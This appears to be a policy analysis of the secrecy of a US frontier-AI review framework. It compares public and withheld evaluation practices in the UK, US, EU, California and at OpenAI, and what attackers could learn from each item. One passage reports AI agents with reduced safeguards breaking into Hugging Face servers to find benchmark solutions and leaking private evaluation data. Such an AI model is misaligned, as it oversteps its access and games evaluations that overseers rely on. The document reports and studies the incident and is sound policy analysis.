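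Reed Albergotti, writing for Semafor, agrees that a wholly secret process does not inspire confidence, and notes that nobody approves medicines or tests the safety of cars this way. But he thinks critics are wrong to suspect the government of concealing something important, because "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He says few people expect anyone to be able to certify a model as safe, and private companies know more about AI safety than officials do. In his view, the head start is what the government can get from a review.

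The two halves of his argument concern different things, results and rules. The head start comes from the results, such as what Kestrel did to the router. Officials could keep those secret and still publish their rules. If the rules contain little, that should reassure anyone who fears a cover-up, but it gives officials no reason to withhold them.

The October letter fits the claim about candour best. A developer that hands over its customer list, or describes a weakness in its safeguards, has to trust that neither will reach a competitor. Some of the framework's text may also be sensitive, because its details might help someone trying to steal a model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which draws on people briefed about the 4 August meeting, describes terms under which reviewers would limit employees' access to a model, store it in a high-security environment and log everyone who uses it. Officials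 have been strict even with the participants. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, on incident reporting, says that companies commented on a draft, but officials did not let them scan or photograph the final text at the August meeting, so they are relying largely on memory.

Albergotti also supports the view that the science is too young for fixed rules. He compares AI with the aeroplanes of the 1920s, which became safe only after decades of new regulation and technical progress. Among officials, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, comes closest to this view. MeriTalk's *Cairncross* reports that he told an industry conference on 29 September that the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" applied uniformly to all companies. But he was objecting to regulation, as he had in Las Vegas, and not to publication. To use his view in defence of a confidential framework,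 someone would have to add that even a voluntary rule becomes difficult to change once it is public, because companies might design models around it and customers might write it into contracts.

The other premises give officials reasons to withhold the threshold, the results and what companies tell them in confidence, but they hardly bear on the timetable. A defender who wants to keep the timetable secret too has to rely mainly on the danger of fixing rules too early.

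### A published framework

Twenty-eight organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to Trump on 9 September asking him to release the framework. Gold (2026) points out in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that the group is unusually broad. Conservative-leaning organisations such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute signed alongside the consumer group Public Citizen.

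These organisations do not all want the same kind of AI policy. In August, R Street's Adam Thierer had complained to Semafor of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", which he expected to be more burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. Rocco's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* reports that Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, was worried that secret rules could not hold AI companies in check. Both men would need the text of the rules to show that the government is doing too much, as Thierer believes, or too little, as Carson fears.

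The signatories ask for the framework's "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". They accept that officials may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions for confidentiality or national security. They do not mention the classified benchmarking process, its tasks or any model's scores. It is debatable whether their request covers the threshold. Under the Order, officials determine the threshold alongside the benchmarking process, which is separate from the framework, but a reader could easily count a threshold among the "standards".

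The framework might disappoint them on this point anyway. People briefed on it told Axios that it does not clearly define "state of the art" or the national security risks that a covered model must also pose.

Their case runs as follows:

1. Through the framework, the government gets first access to the most capable models, and with it the power to deny or restrict everyone else's access.
2. People cannot hold officials to rules that they have not seen.
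3. Congress is considering its own rules for the same models, and needs to know how the existing process works.
4. Officials can black out the sensitive passages and publish the rest.

They conclude that the government should publish the framework with whatever redactions it can justify.

Much of this is familiar from other kinds of public oversight. Carson compares it to banking, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation and depositors need to know that their bank has to meet strong standards. Tech Policy Press points to drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which all involve some mix of published criteria, public comment, and records that courts or journalists can examine later. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. A company can hardly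 volunteer for a scheme whose terms it does not know, and the signatories add that smaller and open-source developers lose most from this secrecy.

Protect Democracy is more concerned with abuse. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them, with no oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. It adds that this administration has used its regulatory power to make companies compete for favourable treatment, and has retaliated against AI companies that refused to allow certain uses of their technology. The public therefore should not assume that officials are acting in good faith.

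The group's argument does not depend on proving favouritism in any particular review. Suppose officials ask Kestrel's developer to limit the model to trusted partners for two months, but ask for only two weeks for a rival's equally capable model. There may be a good reason, such as better safeguards on the rival's model. Without published rules, Kestrel's developer, journalists and senators cannot tell whether there is one.

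The claim that the executive branch chooses who can release a model goes further than the Order, which authorises no licensing requirement, but it is a better fit for some events of last summer. De Mooy lists a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's models under an export control order and two weeks of restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. She also notes that roughly 100 organisations had approved access to models, with no published criteria for choosing them. Officials used export controls for the shutdown, so publishing the framework might not have explained it. This may be why Protect Democracy also wants to know the legal basis for the process. In its memorandum to the court, Protect Democracy (2026) accuses the executive branch of asserting "new, undisclosed authority" over frontier AI.

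The group's original request covered the framework, the participating companies and the legal authority. In September it narrowed this to four categories, which Bot Mutiny sets out:

- the text of the framework;
- the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, which seems to be the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the Order called for;
- the documents that identify the trusted partners;
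- the records that identify the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE.

None of these requests is for a task, an exploit or a model's score. The coalition does not expressly ask for the partners' names either. Publishing the names could let a rival or a patient see whom officials had favoured, but it could also let a thief find out who has access to an unreleased model.

### Public criteria, secret tests and an outside check

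Londoño (2026) argues for narrower secrecy in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He accepts that officials should withhold details that could help somebody mount an AI-powered cyberattack, but thinks "specific, targeted restrictions" would be enough. He sees no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art", or the criteria reviewers use.

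With some help from others, his argument becomes:

1. The purpose of a government evaluation is to give people something better to rely on than the developer's word.
2. They can rely on it only if they know what the reviewers judged and by what standard.
3. The dangerous material is in the tests and the detailed findings, and officials can state the criteria without it.
4. Somebody independent of the reviewers can inspect secret tests and report on whether they are sound.

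It follows that officials should publish the criteria, withhold the test content and let an outsider inspect it.

Londoño gives most of the reasoning about reliance. He sees the evaluator as a second source that confirms a laboratory's claims or finds a flaw in them. If something later goes wrong, a company using the model can tell whether it made a mistake in its own installation or met a problem nobody could have foreseen, but only if the evaluation is public. Secrecy also lets people suspect that an approved developer had friends in the White House, or that a restricted one had enemies there. This hurts even a developer that passed on merit, because the developer cannot point to the rule it satisfied.

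He is less convincing when he complains that the framework gives no assurance about misalignment or loss of control. The Order's benchmarks measure hacking ability, so even publishing every criterion would not show whether a model pursues its own aims.

De Mooy explains in more detail how public criteria and secret tests could fit together, using export control as a precedent. For decades the US government published the encryption bit lengths and hardware performance levels that brought a product under its rules, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, she proposes a public screen, based on computing power or capability, to tell developers whether to expect a review. Officials would then test the model against classified benchmarks.

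Under her scheme, Kestrel's reviewers would have a fixed time limit. If they exceeded it, the release would go ahead unless the government invoked a defined legal power to stop it. They could choose only among five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a time-limited delay to collect more evidence, or restriction under a named legal authority. The developer would get written reasons, with narrow redactions, and could appeal to a different government authority. The public would get prompt notice of any restriction, and annual statistics on how many models officials had reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

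The level that triggers a review can differ from the threshold for designation. Officials could publish the review level and still classify the designation threshold. The developer would then know that a review was coming but not how close Kestrel was to becoming a covered frontier model. That would not satisfy De Mooy, who also wants officials to state which categories of capability lead to designation and what standard of evidence they apply. She doesn't make clear whether they should publish an exact score.

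Neither writer says who should inspect the tests. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres do it, within a process that stays classified. The complete position therefore combines proposals from different sources, and a reader could accept the inspection but reject a public threshold.

Londoño and De Mooy also differ from the coalition in asking for particular information, whether or not it appears in the document the coalition wants. If that document's seven pages do not define "state of the art", the White House could publish them and satisfy the coalition without giving Londoño the definition he wants.

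### Where the positions part

The table compares the three positions on each item that officials could disclose. Some entries under confidentiality are inferences from what officials have done, because they have not explained their policy item by item.

| Item | Confidential framework and tests | Published framework | Public criteria, secret tests, outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | For participating companies only | Public, as far as the framework covers it | Public; Londoño wants "covered model" and "state of the art" defined, and De Mooy wants a public screen |
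| Procedure and timetable | For participating companies only | Public | Public, with a maximum period and release by default |
| Capability measured | Secret beyond the Order's general wording | Public, as far as the framework covers it | Public, at least by category |
| Threshold | Secret, or shared with selected developers and researchers | Unclear; "standards" may include it | Public for Londoño; De Mooy would publish at least the level that triggers a review |
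| Test content | Secret | Not requested | Secret, but open to an outside assessor |
| Results | Secret, or shared with selected developers and researchers | Not requested | Outcomes and yearly statistics public; technical findings secret |
| Decision and reasons | Secret, including the partners' names | Protect Democracy wants the partners' names and the legal authority | Written reasons for the developer; public notice of restrictions; published criteria for choosing partners |
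| Flaws found in other software | Left to the Order's clearinghouse | Protect Democracy wants the clearinghouse's terms for companies, not the flaws | No specific request |

None of these critics asks officials to publish test content. They disagree with the government, and sometimes with each other, on five questions.

Defenders of confidentiality believe attackers would learn something from the threshold itself, whereas Londoño thinks the danger lies in revealing the tests. If he is wrong, officials cannot safely publish the threshold and keep only the tests secret, and the coalition would have to accept much heavier redactions.

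A developer who knows a threshold can tune a model to score just under it, so publication could spoil the tests even if it helped no attacker. The reasons reported from the October letter do not include this risk, although it may be a better argument for a secret threshold than the ones officials have used.

The two sides have different companies in mind when they discuss how secrecy affects developers. Confidentiality may encourage companies inside the process to speak freely, but companies outside it cannot plan for rules they have not read. Both effects could be real, in which case their relative size matters.

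The government and Protect Democracy also dispute whether US law allows officials to keep the criteria secret. A court could rule on that without deciding whether secrecy is good policy.

The remaining question is whether anyone can check a secret test, and Londoño's position depends on the answer more than the others do. If no outsider can inspect the tests, people could know exactly what makes Kestrel a covered frontier model but would still have to trust that the NSA had measured Kestrel correctly.

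## What British, European, Californian and company practice publishes and withholds

Several other reviewers already publish much of what the American process withholds. Britain's testing institute and CAISSI report scores and explain how they obtained them. The European Union and California require developers to publish some information and give other information to officials. OpenAI published its thresholds for hacking ability more than a year before the Order.

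### UK AISI's cyber results

UK AISI publishes enough about its main range, The Last Ones, for an outsider to interpret a score. In April 2026 it published Mythos Preview's result with the number of steps, the token budget and the estimated human working time. In May it added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the range in three of ten attempts. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the range, outlines the attack. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, which requires exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving between machines and reverse-engineering software. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, which are used to track progress in scoring.

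The institute publishes the number of runs, so readers can judge how much weight to give a difference between two models. If two models each had a 45 per cent chance of success on each run, their totals over ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The improvement from three successes to six between two versions of Mythos Preview is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. However, the newer version was also the first model to solve a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

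Cooling Tower also shows why a bare pass or fail can mislead. The range simulates an attack on industrial equipment, and the first version of Mythos Preview failed it. The institute explained that the model got stuck in the office network before reaching the machinery, so the failure was weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial systems.

In the May report, the institute is similarly open about its estimates of how long a task models can complete. Experts had been timed on only a little over a third of the tasks, and the institute relied on estimates for the rest. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. The institute had calculated in February that this length doubled every 4.7 months. To check whether any single model was responsible for that figure, it left out one model at a time, which gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0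 months.

Neither report identifies the vulnerable software on the range or explains how to pass any step. Neither sets a threshold or recommends a restriction, because the institute measures models to inform the government and does not designate them. It also withholds some findings for months. The February estimate was internal until May, and AISI's July 2026 report on open-weight models drew on internal evaluations from 2025.

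The institute disclosed even more about Zero Energy, a harder range built with the security company SpecterOps. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody planted a route through this network, yet both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a fictional research company that keeps its office, management and research systems in three separate Windows environments. The model starts on an attacker's machine without a login for any of them and has to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password. Automated protection runs on the machines, but no security team watches them. The institute switched off a Windows feature that guards stored credentials because the feature worked badly in the simulation.

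The institute also published its mistakes. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal servers from the start, which the researchers, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, call "a position of assumed compromise". Readers who know this can take GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs as evidence of what it can do once inside a network, but not of whether it could have got in. Outsiders could not have made that distinction from the score alone.

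All this became public after the model's release. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month, and the results came out on 1 December. They were still useful to defenders, and on the same day Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to advise organisations to patch within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He expected open-weight models to have comparable abilities during 2027.

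### CAISSI's reports on Chinese models

CAISI's published evaluations are about as detailed as the British ones, but they cover Chinese models. For DeepSeek V4, in May 2026, CAISI named its benchmarks, the software that turned the model into an agent, the chips it ran on and the token budgets for three of the tests. It had also committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

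It even published the formula that combines the results. The method comes from the marking of school examinations, with models as the students and tasks as the questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the scores, and puts them on a scale where a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a given task. Across all subjects, GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 got 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. An outsider can therefore see the basis for the headline claim that DeepSeek was eight months behind, and can object to the method.

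The July report on GLM-5.2 gives cyber scores separately, and here CAISI prints American results beside the Chinese ones:

| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag challenges |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

Both of these tests are public, so developers could study the tests that CAISSI used to measure hacking ability in these two reports. CAISSI made the capture-the-flag test from 285 challenges on a platform that Arizona State University developed. The DeepSeek evaluation also included two tests that the centre describes as held-out and uncontaminated, but they covered abstract reasoning and software engineering.

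CAISSI did not publish the 30 requests in its test of safeguards, each of which asked for help with hacking for a plainly malicious purpose. The report does describe the kinds of request, such as planning an attack, writing an exploit or evading defences, and explains how CAISSI tried to get round refusals with 30 publicly known tricks.

The latest evaluation seems to be the joint report on Kimi K3, which UK AISI and CAISI released on 23 July and updated on 12 August. Kimi K3 never achieved full control of a target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The report discloses less about those models than the GLM-5.2 report does. It states that "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps on The Last Ones and that the best had solved the range in six and seven out of ten attempts, without naming them.

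These reports thus use American models for comparison with Chinese ones. CAISSI has tested many American models before release, but it does not seem to have published a report on any of them since late 2024. In November and December of that year, its predecessor and UK AISI issued joint reports on pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with sections on cyber capabilities. Early access therefore does not require withholding reports, and the current lack of publication is a choice. The centre's formal role does not explain it either, since NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still gives it the task of leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.

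### What European developers tell officials and the public

The European Union's AI Act sets a public, numerical rule for which models fall under its strictest duties. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies as posing systemic risk.

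Kestrel's developer could work out from its training plan whether the rule covers Kestrel. But the number measures computing power, so a hospital can't judge how well Kestrel can hack from its inclusion on the list. A public rule on scope is easy to write when it doesn't have to measure the dangerous capability.

Information about that capability goes mainly to officials. Article 53 requires developers to document a model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" and to give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with methods "reflecting the state of the art".

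Developers can sign the Safety and Security chapter of the general-purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess "cyber offence" as one of four specified risks and define measurable tiers of risk. By the time they put a model on the market, they must normally give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risk acceptable. The report includes their evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. European officials may therefore see some test content that the public does not.

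Signatories publish only a summary for the public, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a model report has to describe the results of the risk assessment only at a high level, so a company could meet this duty without publishing any cyber scores.

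Article 78 requires the officials to "respect the confidentiality of information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks", in order to protect trade secrets and public and national security, among other things. The Order makes a similar promise of confidentiality to developers. But the European duty protects what officials receive under a published law, while the White House has withheld the terms of the framework itself.

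American secrecy could also limit what the AI Office sees. The Code requires an unredacted report unless national security laws that apply to the signatory require redactions. If the NSA shared Kestrel's classified score with its developer, the developer would presumably have to leave that score out of its European report.

### Californian and New York disclosure rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

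The Act does not require the threshold to be a number or to be easy to apply. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore comply with a threshold that ignored models that only make human hackers much more productive.

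When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The Act exempts the summaries sent to the Office from the state's public records law, so Californian officials, like European ones, receive information that the public does not.

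Developers may redact information from their published documents when this is "necessary to protect" trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for redacting allows, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". Readers can therefore see that something is missing and roughly why, and an investigator may be able to get the original later. By contrast, the White House gave its formal reasons for withholding the framework only in response to a lawsuit.

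As first passed in June 2025, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required developers to publish a safety protocol "with appropriate redactions" and let state officials request a version redacted only where federal law required it. Developers also had to keep records of their tests with "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure", which would have preserved the test content for a later check without publishing it. Amendments in 2026 replaced most of this text with wording close to California's, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

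Neither state's law requires a federal agency to publish anything. The laws show only that a developer can disclose its criteria while withholding sensitive details, and they leave it to the developer to write those criteria.

### Company thresholds and system cards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, defines two levels of hacking capability. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities.

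A model reaches the Critical level if it meets either of two conditions, which OpenAI repeated in *Path to Astra*, its September account of preparing GPT-6 Astra for release. The first is that the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. The second is that it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking hardened targets, given only a general goal.

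The policy also requires adequate safeguards before a High model is deployed, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well. OpenAI can set and revise these levels as it likes, but anyone can read them, including the rivals and criminals from whom American officials want to hide their own threshold.

Anthropic has been less definite about hacking. Its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy treated the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" as something to investigate, but set no formal threshold for it. The system card for Mythos Preview, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, discusses a "key capability threshold" under autonomy and covers cyber in a separate chapter. A reader of the 2025 policy could have guessed that Anthropic would worry about a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, but not how good a model would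 have to be before the company restricted it.

System cards summarise tests that readers often cannot repeat. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it retested the model against tricks that had defeated earlier safeguards and ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Readers learn the size of the simulation and OpenAI's conclusion that Astra respects security boundaries better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they cannot check the tasks themselves. The cyber assessment is also partly private, because OpenAI used a mixture of public benchmarks, private benchmarks and expert judgement.

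Outsiders can sometimes make up for this by collecting results from several sources. Epoch AI did so for Mythos Preview after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, but this was possible only because other testers had published their own scores.

The table sets these practices against the seven parts of a review. The column for CAISSI concerns its reports on Chinese models.

| Part of the review | UK AISI | CAISSI | European Union | California | OpenAI |
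|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No rule in its reports | No rule in its reports | Public figure for computing power, and a list of models | Public figures for computing power and revenue | Its own frontier models |
| Procedure and timetable | Runs and budgets public | Set-up and some budgets public | Public deadlines for notices and reports | Public report due by release | Public in outline |
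| Capability measured | Public | Public | Public in outline | Developer describes its approach | Public |
| Threshold | None | None | Developer sets tiers and reports them to officials | Developer describes how it sets one | Public, in words |
| Test content | Private, with an outline | Cyber capability tests public; some safeguard tests private | Samples go to officials | No duty to publish | Partly private |
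| Results | Public for selected models | Public, with American models as comparisons | Detailed to officials; public summary where necessary | Public summary, with redactions | Partly public |
| Decision and reasons | None to make | None to make | Developer's reasons go to officials | Developer describes how it decides | Public, with limited reasons |

The two institutions that publish most about their tests do not set a score at which a model is restricted, so a developer gains little by scoring just below some level on The Last Ones. Their openness shows that a government can publish methods and scores, but it is weaker evidence that a government could publish the level at which it restricts a model. OpenAI's practice is closer to publishing such a level, but the level is vague.

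### Predicting a designation from public wording

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how much an outsider can learn from a public definition. In early August the company concluded that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the model's development, and that a White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical.

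The definition of Critical is based on what a model can do, but OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out that Astra had such capabilities. A cautious company might be unable to rule out a capability long before it had shown that the model had it, so an outsider would have needed to know how much doubt OpenAI tolerates to predict its reaction. SiliconANGLE noted at the time that OpenAI had not specified which of the two Critical conditions Astra might meet.

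High refers to "reasonably hardened" targets and Critical to "hardened" ones, but the definitions don't specify the difference, or how many critical systems count as "many". Critical is stricter than High in other ways, since the model has to devise new strategies or work without human intervention, but two competent testers could still disagree about a borderline model.

Suppose the outsider also had scores. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware:

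| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The improvement is obvious, but it is unclear whether it amounts to Critical. Someone who thought "hardened real-world critical systems" meant the Elite challenges would have predicted that Astra fell short, while someone who thought the Hard ones were enough might have predicted that it reached Critical. The difficulty labels are also puzzling, because both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. There may have been too few challenges for a reliable comparison, or what is hard for people may not be as hard for these models. A reader would need to know more about the tasks to tell.

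Zero Energy matches the second condition more closely. Astra got an objective and no hints, attacked a hardened network and worked out its own route. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* presents the models' behaviour as support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models are Critical. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so the range clearly separates the two generations. But the result came out three months after the designation, and a sceptic could object that a simulated network with a faulty router and no security team is not the hardened target the definition refers to.

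Outsiders could therefore see from the public wording that Astra was moving towards a designation, but not when it would receive one. That would give Kestrel's developer some help in deciding what to test, but not enough information to set a launch date. OpenAI could make its definition easier to apply by stating roughly how many systems count as "many", which defences make a target "hardened", and how confident it must be that a model does not meet the definition. It could do this without publishing any tasks from its private benchmarks.

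## What an attacker would learn from published criteria or tests

OpenAI's public definition of Critical would probably be of little use to a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. A document helps an attacker if it teaches a technique (working code that breaks into a program, say), identifies a target, or reveals a blind spot in somebody's defences. The definition does none of these, but a cyber range published with its solutions might do all three. Publishing information that attackers could already get elsewhere also does little extra harm.

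### What public cyber benchmarks release

Most hacking tests published since 2025 limit the danger by using flaws that the software's makers have already fixed. *CyberGym* (2025) takes its data from public repositories and includes only flaws patched at least three months earlier. *BountyBench* (2025) covers 25 real systems and 40 bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and draws on reports that the finders had released. *ExploitGym* (2026) also includes only patched flaws. If its tests turn up a new flaw, the researchers will withhold the details until there is a patch or 90 days have passed.

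Anyone who downloads these tests gets a convenient collection of flaws and somewhere to practise on them, but not a way into fully updated software. But many organisations do not update their software. IT Brew's *Old vulnerabilities continue to be a blind spot for organizations* (2026) describes TrendAI's research on underground markets where criminals request exploits. Between January 2023 and January 2026, 70 per cent of the requests were for flaws more than two years old, and about 8 per cent for flaws between 10 and 15 years old. Prices ran from $500 to $115,000. Descriptions of old flaws are usually free, so the buyers were presumably paying for working code. A test built on patched flaws therefore gives attackers much more of value if it includes finished exploits than if it includes only the flawed programs.

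*MobileCybench* (2026) separates what to publish from what to withhold in roughly that way. It measures whether agents can find flaws in 13 open-source mobile applications. The researchers released the applications, the software that runs the test and the 495 executable probes used to evaluate agents. They withheld the agents' exploits and run logs, which would give an attacker a working exploit against the versions tested. While building the benchmark, they found 23 previously unreported flaws. They released runnable versions of five that were already public and plan to add the rest as fixes come out.

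Tests with unpatched flaws need more secrecy, but researchers can still publish much about them. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested models on five private software environments, some with flaws that the makers knew about but had not yet fixed. The paper gives the environments code names and withholds the test inputs and detailed scoring rules. It does publish the models' names, the three-hour time limit, the formulas and the scores. In one environment, ENV-D1, the models averaged 0.60 out of 1 for attacking the software and 0.08 for repairing it. If ENV-D1 is real software (one of the five is artificial), both its users and criminals would want to know its name. Without the name, criminals learn only that the models were better at attacking some program than at repairing it.

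Even after a published flaw is patched, an attacker who studies it may find a variant that the patch missed. In the same experiments, a different exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18 per cent) after a repair had stopped the original one. The rate for makers' own patches could be quite different, because AI agents made these repairs, some may have been unfinished, and the intervals were not independent.

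*HackWorld* (2025), which tests agents on flawed web applications, defends its release partly by arguing that similar frameworks are already public. This is a good argument for releasing a test that repeats familiar exercises. But it could also justify any release that goes only slightly beyond the last one, and it does not apply to private ranges.

There seems to be no study of whether publishing an AI cyber evaluation has led to attacks. Researchers instead rely on argument to justify releasing or withholding material. They could test the question by, for example, comparing how often attackers exploit the flaws in *CyberGym* with how often they exploit similar flaws that it left out. For now, confident claims in either direction go beyond the evidence.

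Withholding test content does not remove the danger either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for a benchmark's solutions. Heldt and colleagues note that the agents also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Testers who hold dangerous material must therefore protect it from the model under test as well as from thieves.

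### How quickly attackers use a published flaw

The evidence is better on what happens after someone discloses a flaw in real software. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers saw attackers exploit only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026. However, the number of exploited flaws rose from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in those eight months, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly rate. The researchers suggest that most of the growth comes from flaws that were already public, and that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into working exploits. One group exploited a flaw in remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more did so within a week.

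Other counts are less alarming. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) found no rise by late July in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Estimates of attackers' speed also vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the security company VulnCheck put the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025. An adviser at Recorded Future, another security company, told The Business Times that the average had dropped from 72 hours to 24. The two companies must be measuring different things, but both saw the time fall by at least a third.

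If attackers need only days to exploit a newly patched flaw, a week-old patch offers little protection, and a test that includes the flaw is almost as dangerous as one with an unpatched flaw. The three-month delay in *CyberGym* is more sensible, though the trade in old exploits suggests that no fixed delay would protect everyone.

### What each item would give away

The criteria contain no flaws or exploits, so this evidence applies mainly to the test content. The table lists what attackers could learn from each item officials might publish.

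| Item | Technique | Target | Blind spot | Already public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | None | None | Which models nobody reviews | Mostly, through press reports |
| Procedure and timetable | None | When reviewers hold a model, if the notice names it | None | The 30-day maximum is |
| Capability measured | None | None | Skills that reviewers leave out | Only in the Order's general words |
| Threshold | None | None, unless it describes a real network | How much capability officials tolerate | OpenAI's is, the NSA's is not |
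| Test content | Exploits and routes through a network | Real software with unpatched flaws | Defences that the test shows to be weak | Academic benchmarks are, private ranges are not |
| Results | None | Which model is worth stealing or misusing | How far defences lag behind | Often, after release |
| Decision and reasons | None, unless they explain how safeguards failed | Who holds the model, if partners are named | Weaknesses in a model's safeguards | Partly, for companies' own decisions |
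| Flaws found in other software | How to break in | Everyone who has not patched | What the maker overlooked | Not until somebody discloses them |

A criminal would learn little from the threshold, because trying a released model is a better way to find out what it is good at than reading a government's list of concerns. A foreign intelligence service could use the threshold to estimate what covered models can do, but it can already learn much of this from developers' announcements and UK AISI's published cyber range results.

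Some thresholds would be dangerous to publish. Suppose officials designated any model that could steal data from a federal agency within four hours, because agencies usually notice an intruder by then. Attackers could learn from the published rule how long they usually have before an agency notices them. Officials could instead publish a rule about stealing data from "a monitored network before the defenders respond" and keep the four-hour limit in the secret test. Developers would know what kind of ability counts, but not the exact threshold.

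Publishing the timetable also carries some risk, but only when officials attach it to a particular model. A notice that Kestrel entered review on Monday reveals when copies of an unreleased model are moving between organisations, while a general rule that reviews last up to 30 days does not help a thief. Officials could publish the rule now and the dates of each review after the model's release.

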